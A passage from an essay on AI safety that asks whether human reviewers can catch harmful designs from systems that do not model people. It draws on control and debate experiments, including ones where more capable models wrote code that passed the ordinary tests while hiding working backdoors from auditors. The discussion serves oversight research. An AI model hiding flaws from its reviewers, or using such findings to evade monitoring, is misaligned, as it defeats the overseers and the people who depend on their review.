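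When developers face the same risk repeatedly and a single failure is permanent, their chance of avoiding failure shrinks by the same factor each time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of getting through 69 attempts is about 50%. A city that repeatedly approves irreversible plans accumulates risk in the same way, even if each review seems very reliable.

The Guards in these games were language models, but experiments with people have been more encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. People who followed a debate between two AI models that had the text chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without that help. Those models are now old, and newer ones might be better at helping people or misleading them.

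Debate works well for this task because the debaters can quote from the story, but they would have no such text to quote on what a new sealant will do to people's livers in twenty years.

### Why these results only partly apply to a blind system

The Houdinis tried to win because the researchers had instructed them to. A human-blind designer has no instruction to fool its reviewers and little information about how to do it, so most of the difficulty that comes from deception should disappear. The percentages are therefore too pessimistic about how often people would catch its harmful designs.

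One result from Backdoor Code suggests that some of the difficulty would remain. More capable models won more often as attackers because they were better at writing programs that passed the ordinary tests and still contained a working flaw. The flaws they hid weren't harder to detect. A more capable chemistry system would likewise produce more sealants that pass every leak test. Some of those would be poisonous, and reviewers would have to judge them on something other than whether they work.

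The games also gave the Guards advantages that a reviewer lacks. The villagers knew one player was an enemy, and the code auditors were told to look for hidden behavior. A reviewer reading her four-hundredth bracket has no such reason for suspicion. In Backdoor Code, the attacker also had to supply an input that triggered the flaw, which proved to the researchers that the flaw existed. Nobody can supply equivalent proof of a harm the designer never intended.

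This last difference affects most methods for overseeing capable AI. Debate, for example, gives a weaker judge access to information that the stronger system already has. A good protocol could extract information about decibels and chemical bonds from a human-blind designer, but no amount of questioning will reveal who will be hurt, because the designer does not have that information.

A single gap in ability also poorly describes how these systems compare with their reviewers. A molecule generator would do terribly on Chatbot Arena because it can't hold a conversation. Its reviewers are far better than it is at predicting what upsets people, but far worse at chemistry. Whether they catch a harm depends on which of these abilities they need to recognize it.

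### Whether anyone would use a blind system

Even if human review works, people may prefer systems that need less of it. One reason is Shah's objection, described earlier, that systems without human models are less useful. He thought developers could probably build such systems, but he doubted the strategy would work because it requires people to hold off on building the most useful systems until they have solved the problems with human models.

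Shah thought that could happen either through very strong global coordination or through a single developer getting far enough ahead to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI. That developer's system would have to help without predicting how society would respond, so people would have to come up with most of the plan themselves. He found this particularly unlikely.

When Shah and Garrabrant discussed the question in 2021, Shah guessed that an approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoids human models. Garrabrant thought systems without human models had only a small chance of being enough to save the world, but that the chance justified research because he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives. They also disagreed about what developers would do by default. Shah expected them to train systems on human feedback whether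 or not anyone worried about safety, because that is much easier than writing down an objective.

A human-aware checker makes the objection stronger. To judge designs well, the checker needs a good model of people and must know a fair amount of science. If the city trusts a system like that, a competitor will ask why it doesn't let the same system do the designing. The best answer is that a checker needs less trust, because it can be worse at chemistry than the designer and its output can be a single number. But the competitor's system would be cheaper to run and could explain its designs to customers.

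One reply is to use systems that do not model people only for scientific tasks where knowledge of people adds little. Shah favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He offered AlphaFold as an example of useful science by such a system, although he would have bet against training one to reason well about science in general. General-purpose language models now produce new mathematics too, so a system that does not model people would have to match them in its own field.

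Review is also less of a disadvantage in some fields than in others. A new drug normally needs years of clinical trials whether or not the system that designed it models people, so a blind system loses little by needing human review. Review is a much greater disadvantage for a software company whose competitors release code the afternoon it is written.

Drexler was more optimistic about competition in general. He argued that human oversight adds value to design because its purpose is to get people what they want. He also expected people to keep control of strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. This is plausible for a railway line that a city plans once a decade, but harder to apply to 80,000 small designs, each of which may not be worth the time it takes to read.

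The other reply is to coordinate, so that careful developers don't lose out to careless ones. Governments could require everyone to use blind designers for certain tasks, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that a system doesn't model people, which would mean examining its training data, internal workings and the tools it can reach. A rule that every design must pass a specified review is easier to enforce, because inspectors can compare what a company has released with what its reviewers have signed. Such a rule would also remove much of the cost advantage of skipping review, whichever kind of system a company uses.

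A ban on using general AI systems for design would take much stronger coordination. Governments able to enforce one could probably also slow the development of those systems, which would give reviewers more time even if nobody built a blind designer.
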